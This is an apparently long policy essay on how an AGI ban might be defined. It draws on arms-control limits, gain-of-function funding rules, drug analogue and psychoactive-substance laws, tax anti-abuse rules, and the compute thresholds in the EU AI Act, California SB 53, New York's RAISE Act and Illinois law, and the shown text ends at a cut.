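The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. Several nuclear powers at first wanted to allow small tests but disagreed about how small. In 1995 the United States announced that it would support a ban on tests of any yield, and the other nuclear powers later accepted this zero-yield standard. The State Department told the Senate that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably have caused problems. American officials said in 2019 that Russia had probably not kept to the standard, which Russia denied. A very small test is hard to detect from outside the country, and the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force. It still lacks ratifications from countries including the United States, China and Russia,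 which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The missile figures come closest to the bright lines Hernández wanted, though they govern exports, not possession. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime start from a strong presumption against selling any missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. India and Russia long advertised their BrahMos cruise missile as having a range of 290 km, and announced a longer-range version after India joined the regime in 2016. In 1993 the members added a purpose test to cover missiles below those limits, so the same presumption applies to a missile of any size if a member judges that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

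Hernández could have chosen better examples. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly charged that the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists disagreed. Shock waves travelled more easily through the rock beneath the main Soviet test site than beneath Nevada, so a formula based on American tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. The treaty's limit was precise, but estimates of the explosions' size were not precise enough to settle the dispute, and the two countries eventually agreed to take measurements at each other's test sites.

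The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also set a numerical limit. Among other restrictions, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could check this by weighing the uranium, without arguing about definitions. In July 2019, more than a year after the United States had left the deal, they reported that Iran had passed the limit. This supports Hernández's view that a number makes a violation easy to recognise, but the limit did not make either government stay within the agreement.

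### Virus research and foreseeable results

Most virologists who make a virus more dangerous are trying to protect people from it. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn whether the virus might evolve that ability naturally. Critics worried that the altered virus could escape. A ban on trying to cause a pandemic would not have covered either team, so the United States began to regulate such "gain-of-function" research based on the results scientists could expect.

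In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could "reasonably" be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH later exempted 10 of them.

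The government replaced the pause in December 2017 with reviews by a federal committee. The committee would examine research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly virulent and able to spread uncontrollably among people. It examined only three projects over the next five years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained in 2023 that officials had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The funding agency chose which projects to send to the committee, so the scope of the reviews depended largely on how the agency's staff interpreted that phrase.

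The most bitter dispute concerned experiments in Wuhan, China, where scientists used NIH money to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH said the rules did not apply because nobody had reason to expect these viruses to infect people. Senator Rand Paul said the work was gain-of-function research by any ordinary meaning of the term. NIH had required EcoHealth Alliance, the nonprofit that held the grant, to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times better than the original. Even with this numerical limit, the two disagreed about what EcoHealth had to report and when. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that a hybrid made mice sicker, which EcoHealth disputed.

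Researchers at Boston University raised a different difficulty in 2022, when they put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 virus. Whether they had "enhanced" a virus depended on which parent one compared the hybrid with. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the original virus killed all of them. The university also said that the rules did not cover the study because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

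In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that would send more experiments to special review, though fewer than it had first proposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times* that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Wolinetz (2024) argued to a Senate committee that July that oversight had to be flexible because policy seldom changes as quickly as science.

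The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts called the order's wording vague and overly broad, and feared that it would stop useful, low-risk studies. In June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would carry out the order. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end funding for such research by foreign groups in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

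About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The government also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection with a pathogen. People had wanted the rule mainly because of flu viruses and coronaviruses, but it also stopped a good deal of other work.

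### The 2026 ban

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

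- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, or better at spreading
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

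In this definition, "seeks" covers what the researchers are trying to do, "achieves" covers what they have done, and "substantial risk" covers results they neither wanted nor have yet produced. The first two triggers resemble the objective and effect in the EU's ban on manipulation. In an AGI ban, the third would let officials stop a company whose next model might turn out to be AGI, even if the company was not trying to build it.

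The third condition is also the hardest to apply. The policy has a second category for experiments that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, which may go ahead after an independent federal body reviews them. To fall into this category, an experiment must have a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing the outcome, in the judgment of relevant experts. If experts put the chance that an experiment will help a virus spread at 4 per cent, that is probably enough to require a review. But readers of the policy could disagree about whether 4 per cent is also "substantial", which would make the experiment ineligible for funding. Lipsitch thought officials could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

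The head of a project makes the first decision, stating in writing before applying for money whether the work falls into either category. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the university helps to weigh its risks and benefits. The funding agency then checks the application, and the federal body should give its recommendation within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that work was not covered. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise the problem can lose its grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years, which comes close to strict liability.

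In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the review of borderline experiments because no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce. The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Wain-Hobson and the society were both reacting to the government's decision to replace lists of pathogens with a general judgment about risk, which covers germs that nobody had thought to list along with many that hardly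 anyone fears.

In September 2026, RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* recommended that agencies write objective criteria for applying the definition, which both human experts and AI systems could use in reviews. Such criteria would add rules for applying the standard without changing the standard itself. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. NIH was keeping the suspended projects paused until it had written its own requirements, so some scientists had waited well over a year to learn whether their research was forbidden.

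Companies that make DNA to order faced a similar problem that autumn. They traditionally compared a customer's order with the genes of known dangerous organisms. A new federal standard, due to apply from 13 October, requires them to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list. Function is a better guide to danger than resemblance, but it is much harder to determine from a DNA sequence. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted 11 days before the deadline that the promised guidance had not appeared. NIH issued instructions for its grant recipients in November and gave them until July 2027 to start buying only from suppliers that comply.

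### Materials, inspectors and money

Bomb material is hard to make, which gives nuclear inspectors an advantage that doesn't depend on how a treaty is drafted. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, and making enough for a bomb requires a reactor and a plant to separate it from spent fuel. Enriching uranium takes a large facility too. Inspectors can weigh the material, compare the result with the accounts and ask where any missing material has gone, without having to know what the government intends. Germs are harder to track because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial and destroy it before inspectors arrive.

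The chemical treaty depends more on inspectors' access. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, but they mostly visited sites that governments had directed them to. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A joint investigation by the UN and the treaty's organisation concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, killing dozens of people. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

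The American virus policy relies on federal funding for enforcement. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, warns institutions that scientists who falsely certify their work may have to repay the government under the False Claims Act. Universities that take federal grants must also report risky work funded by others. But the government can only "strongly" encourage a laboratory with no federal money to follow the same procedures, and the policy acknowledges that a ban on privately funded research would need a new law. Funding conditions would therefore be weak against the large AI developers, which have private money.

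The largest AI training runs need thousands of chips that, like plutonium, are scarce and expensive, which is why some draft AI treaties borrow from nuclear arms control. Inspectors could count those chips before training began. A trained model is more like a germ, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it at almost no cost. Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training did.

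## Designer drugs and tax avoidance: broad clauses against evasion

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 names the drugs it controls in schedules, so a chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may get an unlisted drug with much the same effect. In 1979, a version of the painkiller fentanyl with one added methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) began killing people in California. After officials listed it in 1981, chemists sold other versions.

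### Drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones

Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act (the Analogue Act). It covers drugs intended for human consumption whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest schedules. The drug must also have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The law treats such a drug as one on the strictest schedule.

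Congress left out the "and" between the conditions for an illegal analogue, so courts had to read in the requirement that a substance meet more than one of them. Prosecutors argued that any one condition was enough. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Judge Babcock of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado answered that this reading would make alcohol and caffeine illegal analogues, since in concentrated form they can affect the nervous system as strongly as a listed drug. It would also cover powdered sugar if a dealer passed it off as cocaine. He required a similar structure in every case, and several appeals courts have agreed, according to a later opinion on FindLaw.

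Prosecutors had charged Damon Forbes and others with distributing alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), which the drug company Upjohn marketed as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrew after some patients suffered toxic effects. A chemical supplier still sold it by post. The government claimed that AET was substantially similar in structure to DMT and DET, two listed hallucinogens. One chemist from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agreed because all three are tryptamines, but another DEA chemist disagreed because one of AET's nitrogen atoms has fewer carbon groups attached than its counterpart in DMT and DET. Two pharmacologists testified for the defence that the structures were different. The government's witness conceded that reputable scientists did not agree on a method for deciding whether structures are substantially similar.

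Babcock dismissed the case, holding that the definition was void for vagueness as applied to AET. The same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes in 1990 because the chemists disagreed. Babcock found that nothing had changed since then except the prosecutors and "their hand-picked DEA chemists". He added that Congress had wanted to stop people from altering a molecule to get round the law, and the defendants had not done that.

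The government closed this gap by adding AET to the strictest schedule in 1993. About ten years later, the indictment in *United States v. Klecker* included a drug that prosecutors called an analogue of AET, so a drug whose own status had been too uncertain for a trial was now a benchmark for judging others. Klecker had also sold a drug known as "Foxy", which the DEA added to the schedules after his indictment. After two days of testimony, the trial court found that Foxy was an analogue of DET and that the Act was not vague.

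Most courts have rejected the vagueness argument, including a federal appeals court that considered *Forbes* directly (opinion on Justia). But a seller can't infer much about one molecule from a ruling on another. Nearly 40 years after Congress passed the Act, the *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024) asked the Supreme Court whether it was too vague to cover XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid.

The Supreme Court had dealt with a different question in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reprints. Stephen McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. He often labelled them "not for human consumption", or stated on the packet that they contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. The labels used the Act's wording, but a jury convicted him.

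The Court set the judgment aside because the trial judge had not told the jury everything that McFadden had to know. Prosecutors could prove knowledge in two ways. They could show that he knew the drug was a controlled one, even if he could not identify it. Or they could show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court repeated its view that requiring knowledge makes a vague law easier to defend. Chief Justice John Roberts objected to part of the reasoning, because someone can know exactly which drug he has without knowing that it is controlled. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

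Prosecutors enforcing an AGI law could use either kind of proof, showing that an engineer knew her company was hiding a forbidden project or that she knew the test results that made the project forbidden. In the second case, as in obscenity law, her own definition of AGI would be no defense. A legislature could also ban models "substantially similar" to a named dangerous model in both design and ability. Requiring both would exclude narrow programs, much as the structural test for drugs excludes coffee. But AI researchers would probably disagree about which designs were similar, as the DEA's chemists did about molecules.

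### Banning drugs by what they do

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines substances by their effects rather than their chemical structure. It bans producing or supplying, for human consumption, any substance that can affect someone's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That would include tea and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, food and medicines, along with drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Suppliers can go to prison for up to seven years. Possession is a crime only in prisons and other places of custody.

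Shops obeyed quickly. In the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), police forces reported that within six months 31 "head shops", which sell drug paraphernalia, had shut down and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. The authorities hardly needed the Act's warning notices. Of the 28 police forces that answered in England and Wales, only three had issued any, nine in total. One officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had closed before the police could deliver a letter.

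The Act had less effect on people who were already hiding from the police. Street dealers became the main source of the drugs, and use remained high among prisoners and homeless people. Use fell considerably among adults in general, though the review could not prove that the Act caused the fall, because the Act applied to the whole country at once. The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), from a group that campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, called the same review an admission of "extensive failure". The two disagreed mainly about how much closing the shops matters if dealers take over the trade. For an AGI ban, stopping businesses that operate openly would matter a good deal, because the largest developers have offices, investors and business licences to lose, which makes them more like the shops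 than the dealers.

New drugs also kept appearing. The review suggested that chemists still had a reason to avoid the 1971 Act, which carries heavier penalties, and might also be designing drugs to evade other countries' laws. British officials therefore kept adding drugs to the 1971 Act's list, including 29 in June 2017. When a law bans drugs by their effect, prosecutors still need evidence of that effect. If nobody had tested a new compound, the police had to decide whether the tests were worth paying for.

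The definition proved hard to apply to poppers, alkyl nitrites that people inhale for a brief rush. The government had expected the ban to cover them. In January 2016 the Conservative MP Crispin Blunt told the House of Commons that he used poppers and objected to banning them. Two months later the government's scientific advisers concluded that poppers act on blood vessels outside the brain and affect the mind only indirectly, so the Act didn't cover them. Ministers accepted this, but in *R v Rochester* (2018), a case about nitrous oxide, the Court of Appeal reasoned that an indirect effect could be enough, which left the status of poppers in doubt.

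Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is both an anaesthetic and a common recreational drug. Some defendants argued that it was exempt as a medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument for canisters that were not made for medical use and that the seller intended purely for recreation. In *Rochester* it also rejected the argument that the gas was not psychoactive. The review, however, found no sign that the Act had reduced use of the gas. In November 2023 ministers added nitrous oxide to the 1971 Act's list, against their advisers' recommendation, and made possession a crime.

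### The British rule against abusive tax schemes

Tax advisers look for gaps in a statute much as chemists look for gaps in a list of banned drugs. Many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of a scheme even if it complies with every specific provision. Britain's version is the general anti-abuse rule in the *Finance Act 2013*, which covers income tax, corporation tax, inheritance tax and several others. According to the British tax authority (HMRC 2018), the rule grew out of a study led by the barrister Graham Aaronson, who recommended a narrow rule. He thought a broader one would leave ordinary businesses so uncertain that the government would need an elaborate system for approving transactions in advance.

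For the rule to apply, HMRC must prove that gaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangements. It must also prove that they were abusive, meaning that they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test, because the taxpayer wins if a sensible person could think the scheme reasonable, even if the judge does not.

In *Forbes*, disagreement among experts made the law unconstitutional as applied to one drug. Under the British test, reasonable disagreement is a defence, so HMRC can lose a doubtful case without putting the whole rule at risk. A similar AGI clause might forbid a research plan only if nobody could reasonably regard it as anything but an attempt to build AGI. The clause would cover a company that announced that aim and designed its training to match, but companies with a plausible commercial explanation,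 which most large developers have, would usually escape it.

Before HMRC can use the rule, it must ask an advisory panel of outside experts whether the arrangements were reasonable. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that such a panel would tolerate more avoidance than the public would. In its first opinion, in July 2017, the panel unanimously sided with HMRC against a scheme for rewarding employees in gold bullion. In such schemes, staff typically sold the gold for cash but claimed they owed no income tax because they had also promised to pay its value into a trust one day. By 2019 the panel had given 12 opinions in less than two years, all for HMRC, according to Ross Martin's *GAAR opinions disguised remuneration using bonds and gilts*.

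That record is weaker evidence than it looks because HMRC chooses which cases the panel sees. *HMRC will focus on mass market schemes after successful first GAAR panel*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, predicted that HMRC would refer mass-marketed schemes and avoid risking a defeat over a large corporate deal. Several of the 12 opinions concerned nearly identical schemes. However, the panel does not always find abuse. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022* (2022) presents a case about repaying a company loan as guidance on when arrangements may not be abusive.

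The panel's opinions aren't binding, but Tax Journal's *GAAR opinions appeals* notes that people take them seriously because of the panel members' reputation. In one case before the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, HMRC relied on the rule only in case its ordinary arguments failed. Murray (2020) complains that later laws have eroded the safeguards by letting HMRC issue provisional notices before the panel has considered a case.

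There are few figures for the rule's effect, and any schemes it deters are hard to count. The Treasury minister Mel Stride (2018), in *Tax Avoidance*, told Parliament that the government expected the rule to raise £235 million. He argued that revenue was the wrong measure of success because the rule's main purpose was deterrence, and said initial evidence suggested that it was working.

When the rule began, a taxpayer who lost had to pay the missing tax and interest, which is little worse than paying on time. Since 2016 HMRC has also been able to charge a penalty of up to 60 per cent of the tax, as Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour* explains. Suppose a scheme would save G pounds in tax, the penalty for losing is F pounds, and the chance of losing is p. Ignoring interest and advisers' fees, the scheme is worth trying if:

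(1 − p) × G > p × F

A taxpayer who stands to save £100,000 and risks a £60,000 penalty comes out ahead on average unless the chance of losing exceeds 62.5 per cent. If HMRC catches only one scheme in five, the penalty would have to exceed four times the tax saved for schemes to lose money on average.

### Does vagueness deter tax avoidance in Japan?

In the discussion of *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, the commenter from Tokyo, whom Hernández calls Harold, offered Japan as a counterexample to her argument about tax avoidance. He wrote that the country's National Tax Agency decides when a company has violated the spirit of the law, "regardless of the law's text". He thought the agency's professionalism kept these decisions from becoming corrupt or unpredictable. The agency also publishes answers to questions from companies' lawyers, but these don't protect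 a company that exploits their loopholes in bad faith.

Japanese tax officials have less freedom than he suggested. Article 84 of the constitution requires taxes to have a basis in law, and courts enforce it against the tax agency. Japan has narrower provisions instead of a general rule like Britain's. They let the agency disregard certain transactions, such as those of closely held companies or those in a corporate reorganisation, if they would "unjustly" reduce tax. The agency has won some prominent cases and lost others.

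| Case | What the taxpayer did | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| Takefuji (2011) | The founder's son moved to Hong Kong before receiving shares as a gift | Taxpayer |
| IBM (2016) | A holding company recorded losses of about ¥400 billion on sales of shares within the group | Taxpayer |
| Yahoo Japan (2016) | Yahoo bought a company with large losses and used them to reduce its own tax | Tax agency |
| Universal Music (2022) | A Japanese unit deducted interest on a large loan from within the group | Taxpayer |
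| Inherited flats (2022) | A man in his nineties borrowed heavily to buy flats that the tax rules undervalued | Tax agency |

The Takefuji case contradicts the claim about ignoring the text. The tax agency had charged the son of a consumer-lending magnate about ¥130 billion in gift tax, arguing that he had moved abroad to avoid it. The Supreme Court held that he was not resident in Japan under the statute, whatever his motive, and that closing the loophole was the legislature's job. The government had to return the money with interest.

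The Yahoo case supports Harold better. One condition for Yahoo to use the other company's losses after a merger was that a senior director of one of the companies stay on in management. Yahoo's president became a vice-president of the other company about three months before the merger, which technically met the condition. The Supreme Court let the agency disregard this as an abuse of the rules. It considered whether the steps were unnatural and whether they had a reasonable business purpose other than saving tax.

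The case of the flats supports his point about published guidance. The buyer's heirs used the tax agency's published method to value two buildings at roughly ¥330 million, though they had cost about ¥1.4 billion, and reported that they owed no inheritance tax. The agency used a professional appraisal instead. The Supreme Court upheld this because the published method was not law and applying it would have been seriously unfair to other taxpayers.

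The agency also gives written answers about planned transactions and publishes them, but it does not accept questions about transactions meant mainly to reduce tax. Its usual surcharge for underpaid tax is only 10 or 15 per cent, rising to 35 per cent or more for concealment. By the calculation above, a 15 per cent surcharge deters a scheme only if the taxpayer's chance of losing is at least 87 per cent. In recent years taxpayers have won, in whole or in part, fewer than one tax lawsuit in ten.

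The cases therefore support a narrower claim than Harold's. A Japanese company cannot safely rely on the letter of a tax rule or of the agency's guidance, but the agency has to base its objection on a statute and persuade a judge. Harold gave no figures comparing tax avoidance in Japan with other countries, and we cannot tell from court reports how many schemes companies abandoned out of caution.

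### What an AGI clause could borrow

The British panel is credible because its members know the field and don't work for HMRC. Finding similar people for AI would be harder, since many people who understand the largest training runs work for, or own shares in, the companies that conduct them. A legislature could require panel members to sell their shares and stay out of the industry for some years, though this would shrink an already small group of candidates.

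Advance rulings, like the approvals in merger law, would work better for AGI than for tax, where Aaronson worried about how many ordinary businesses would want them. An AI regulator should not copy the Japanese agency's refusal to answer questions from people who want to get round the rules, because it would want to hear from the company closest to the legal limit before that company started training.

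A useful record of decisions would be harder to build for AI than for tax. HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) explains that HMRC publishes panel opinions only if it can make them anonymous. That is possible when hundreds of taxpayers have bought the same scheme. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so readers would guess whose project an opinion described. To publish its opinions, the regulator would have to name the company, with its permission or under a legal duty.

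Penalties are the hardest part to borrow. If a company thinks a secret AGI project would earn it $1 trillion and sees an even chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be $1 trillion to make the project not worth the risk. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so fines alone would not deter a company that expected to earn that much. Inspections could raise the chance of detection, and prison sentences could deter managers who would not have to pay the company's fine themselves. Since 2024, Canada's anti-avoidance rule has carried a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax benefit, but taxpayers who disclose the transaction in time do not have to pay it. An AI law could similarly spare a company that reported a doubtful project before starting it.

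HMRC can cancel a tax advantage years later and recover roughly what the public finances lost, but an order to delete an illegal AI model would achieve little once someone had copied the model.

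## Computing-power thresholds in the EU, American states and draft treaties

A limit on computing power can apply before there is a model for anyone to copy. The European Union and three American states use such thresholds to decide which AI developers owe extra duties. Some draft treaties would go further and forbid every training run above a certain size.

### Estimating the computation

Developers can estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

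FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about:

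6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the same model would cross at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Under guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error. A company could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25.

It is not always obvious how many parameters to count. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. Counting the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for the model in their draft treaty. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and put V3 far above the EU's threshold. The lower figure is right because the chips do no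 arithmetic with the inactive parameters. But outsiders can calculate this only because DeepSeek published the details, which the leading American companies usually don't do.

The formula also works less well for newer training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same problem many times and learn mainly from the attempts that succeed. Failed attempts also take computation, so a company that counts only the text its model learned from will underestimate the total.

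### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a shortcut to a vaguer test. Under *Article 51*, which the European Commission reproduces online, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory notes and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is a standard whose content changes whenever somebody releases a better model.

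The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission under Article 52 within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can argue in the notification that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough, as the accounting firm EY (2025) explains. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the arguments must concern what the model can do. A promise to use it only for harmless work would presumably not be enough.

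If the company fails to persuade the Commission, it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. The Commission may also ask a company to withdraw a model from the market, and can fine it for refusing. Such a request is the closest the Act comes to banning a general-purpose model, and officials have to justify it by the risk, not merely by the model's exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

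A company that stops training at 8 × 10^24 operations still meets the legal test if its model is as good as the best ones. The Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's *Annex XIII*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, starting with the model's parameters, data and training computation. They also include benchmark results, how autonomous the model is and how easily it learns new tasks, all of which appear in definitions of AGI. Another criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

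The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP mainly determines who has the burden of proof. Above it, the company has to show that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, while below it the Commission has to show that the model is more capable. The Commission also has to notice the model, which is harder when the developer has no automatic duty to report it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing many duties for high-risk systems, but the official text shows no change to Article 51. The Commission can change the threshold through a "delegated act", which the European Parliament or the member governments can block. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The threshold is therefore easier to update than an ordinary statute, though the figure is still the one that legislators adopted in 2024.

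An AGI ban could borrow this structure by presuming that any training run above the threshold is illegal unless the developer proves that it could not produce AGI. A European company that loses the argument has to do more testing, but under a ban the developer would lose the project. The developer would also have to make its case before training, when it had no finished model to test.

### Three American states

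California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and impose lighter duties. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in early 2026 to resemble SB 53. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In all three states, a developer that crosses the threshold is a "frontier developer". One with annual revenue of about $500 million or more is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

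| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for stricter duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
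| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Californian law, reproduced in full as *California SB 53* (2025) in the AGORA database of AI legislation, requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.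 The law thus uses a number to define which companies it covers, but defines the risks they must plan for by harmful outcomes.

California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and ran out of money halfway would have been covered from the first day of training. Even a compute threshold may therefore depend on intent if the law applies before training ends. Intent to use that much computing power is much easier to prove than intent to build AGI, because the company's budget and chip orders would show how large a run it planned.

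Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. Under the revenue test, such a company could spend billions of dollars on a training run without becoming a large frontier developer, unless a richer company controlled it. It would still have to report serious incidents, but California would not require it to publish a safety plan, and Illinois would not require an audit.

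New York's original bill would have treated such a company differently. According to the National Law Review, it applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this with the revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The final law also omits the bill's ban on large developers releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

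Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the result. It checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own safety plan, but cannot stop a training run.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from its passage through the legislature, has a section worded almost like a ban. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a year's penalties would be less than 0.1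 per cent of that. A legislature could turn this into a licensing system by requiring the statement to include a research plan and letting officials reject it.

### What training computation misses

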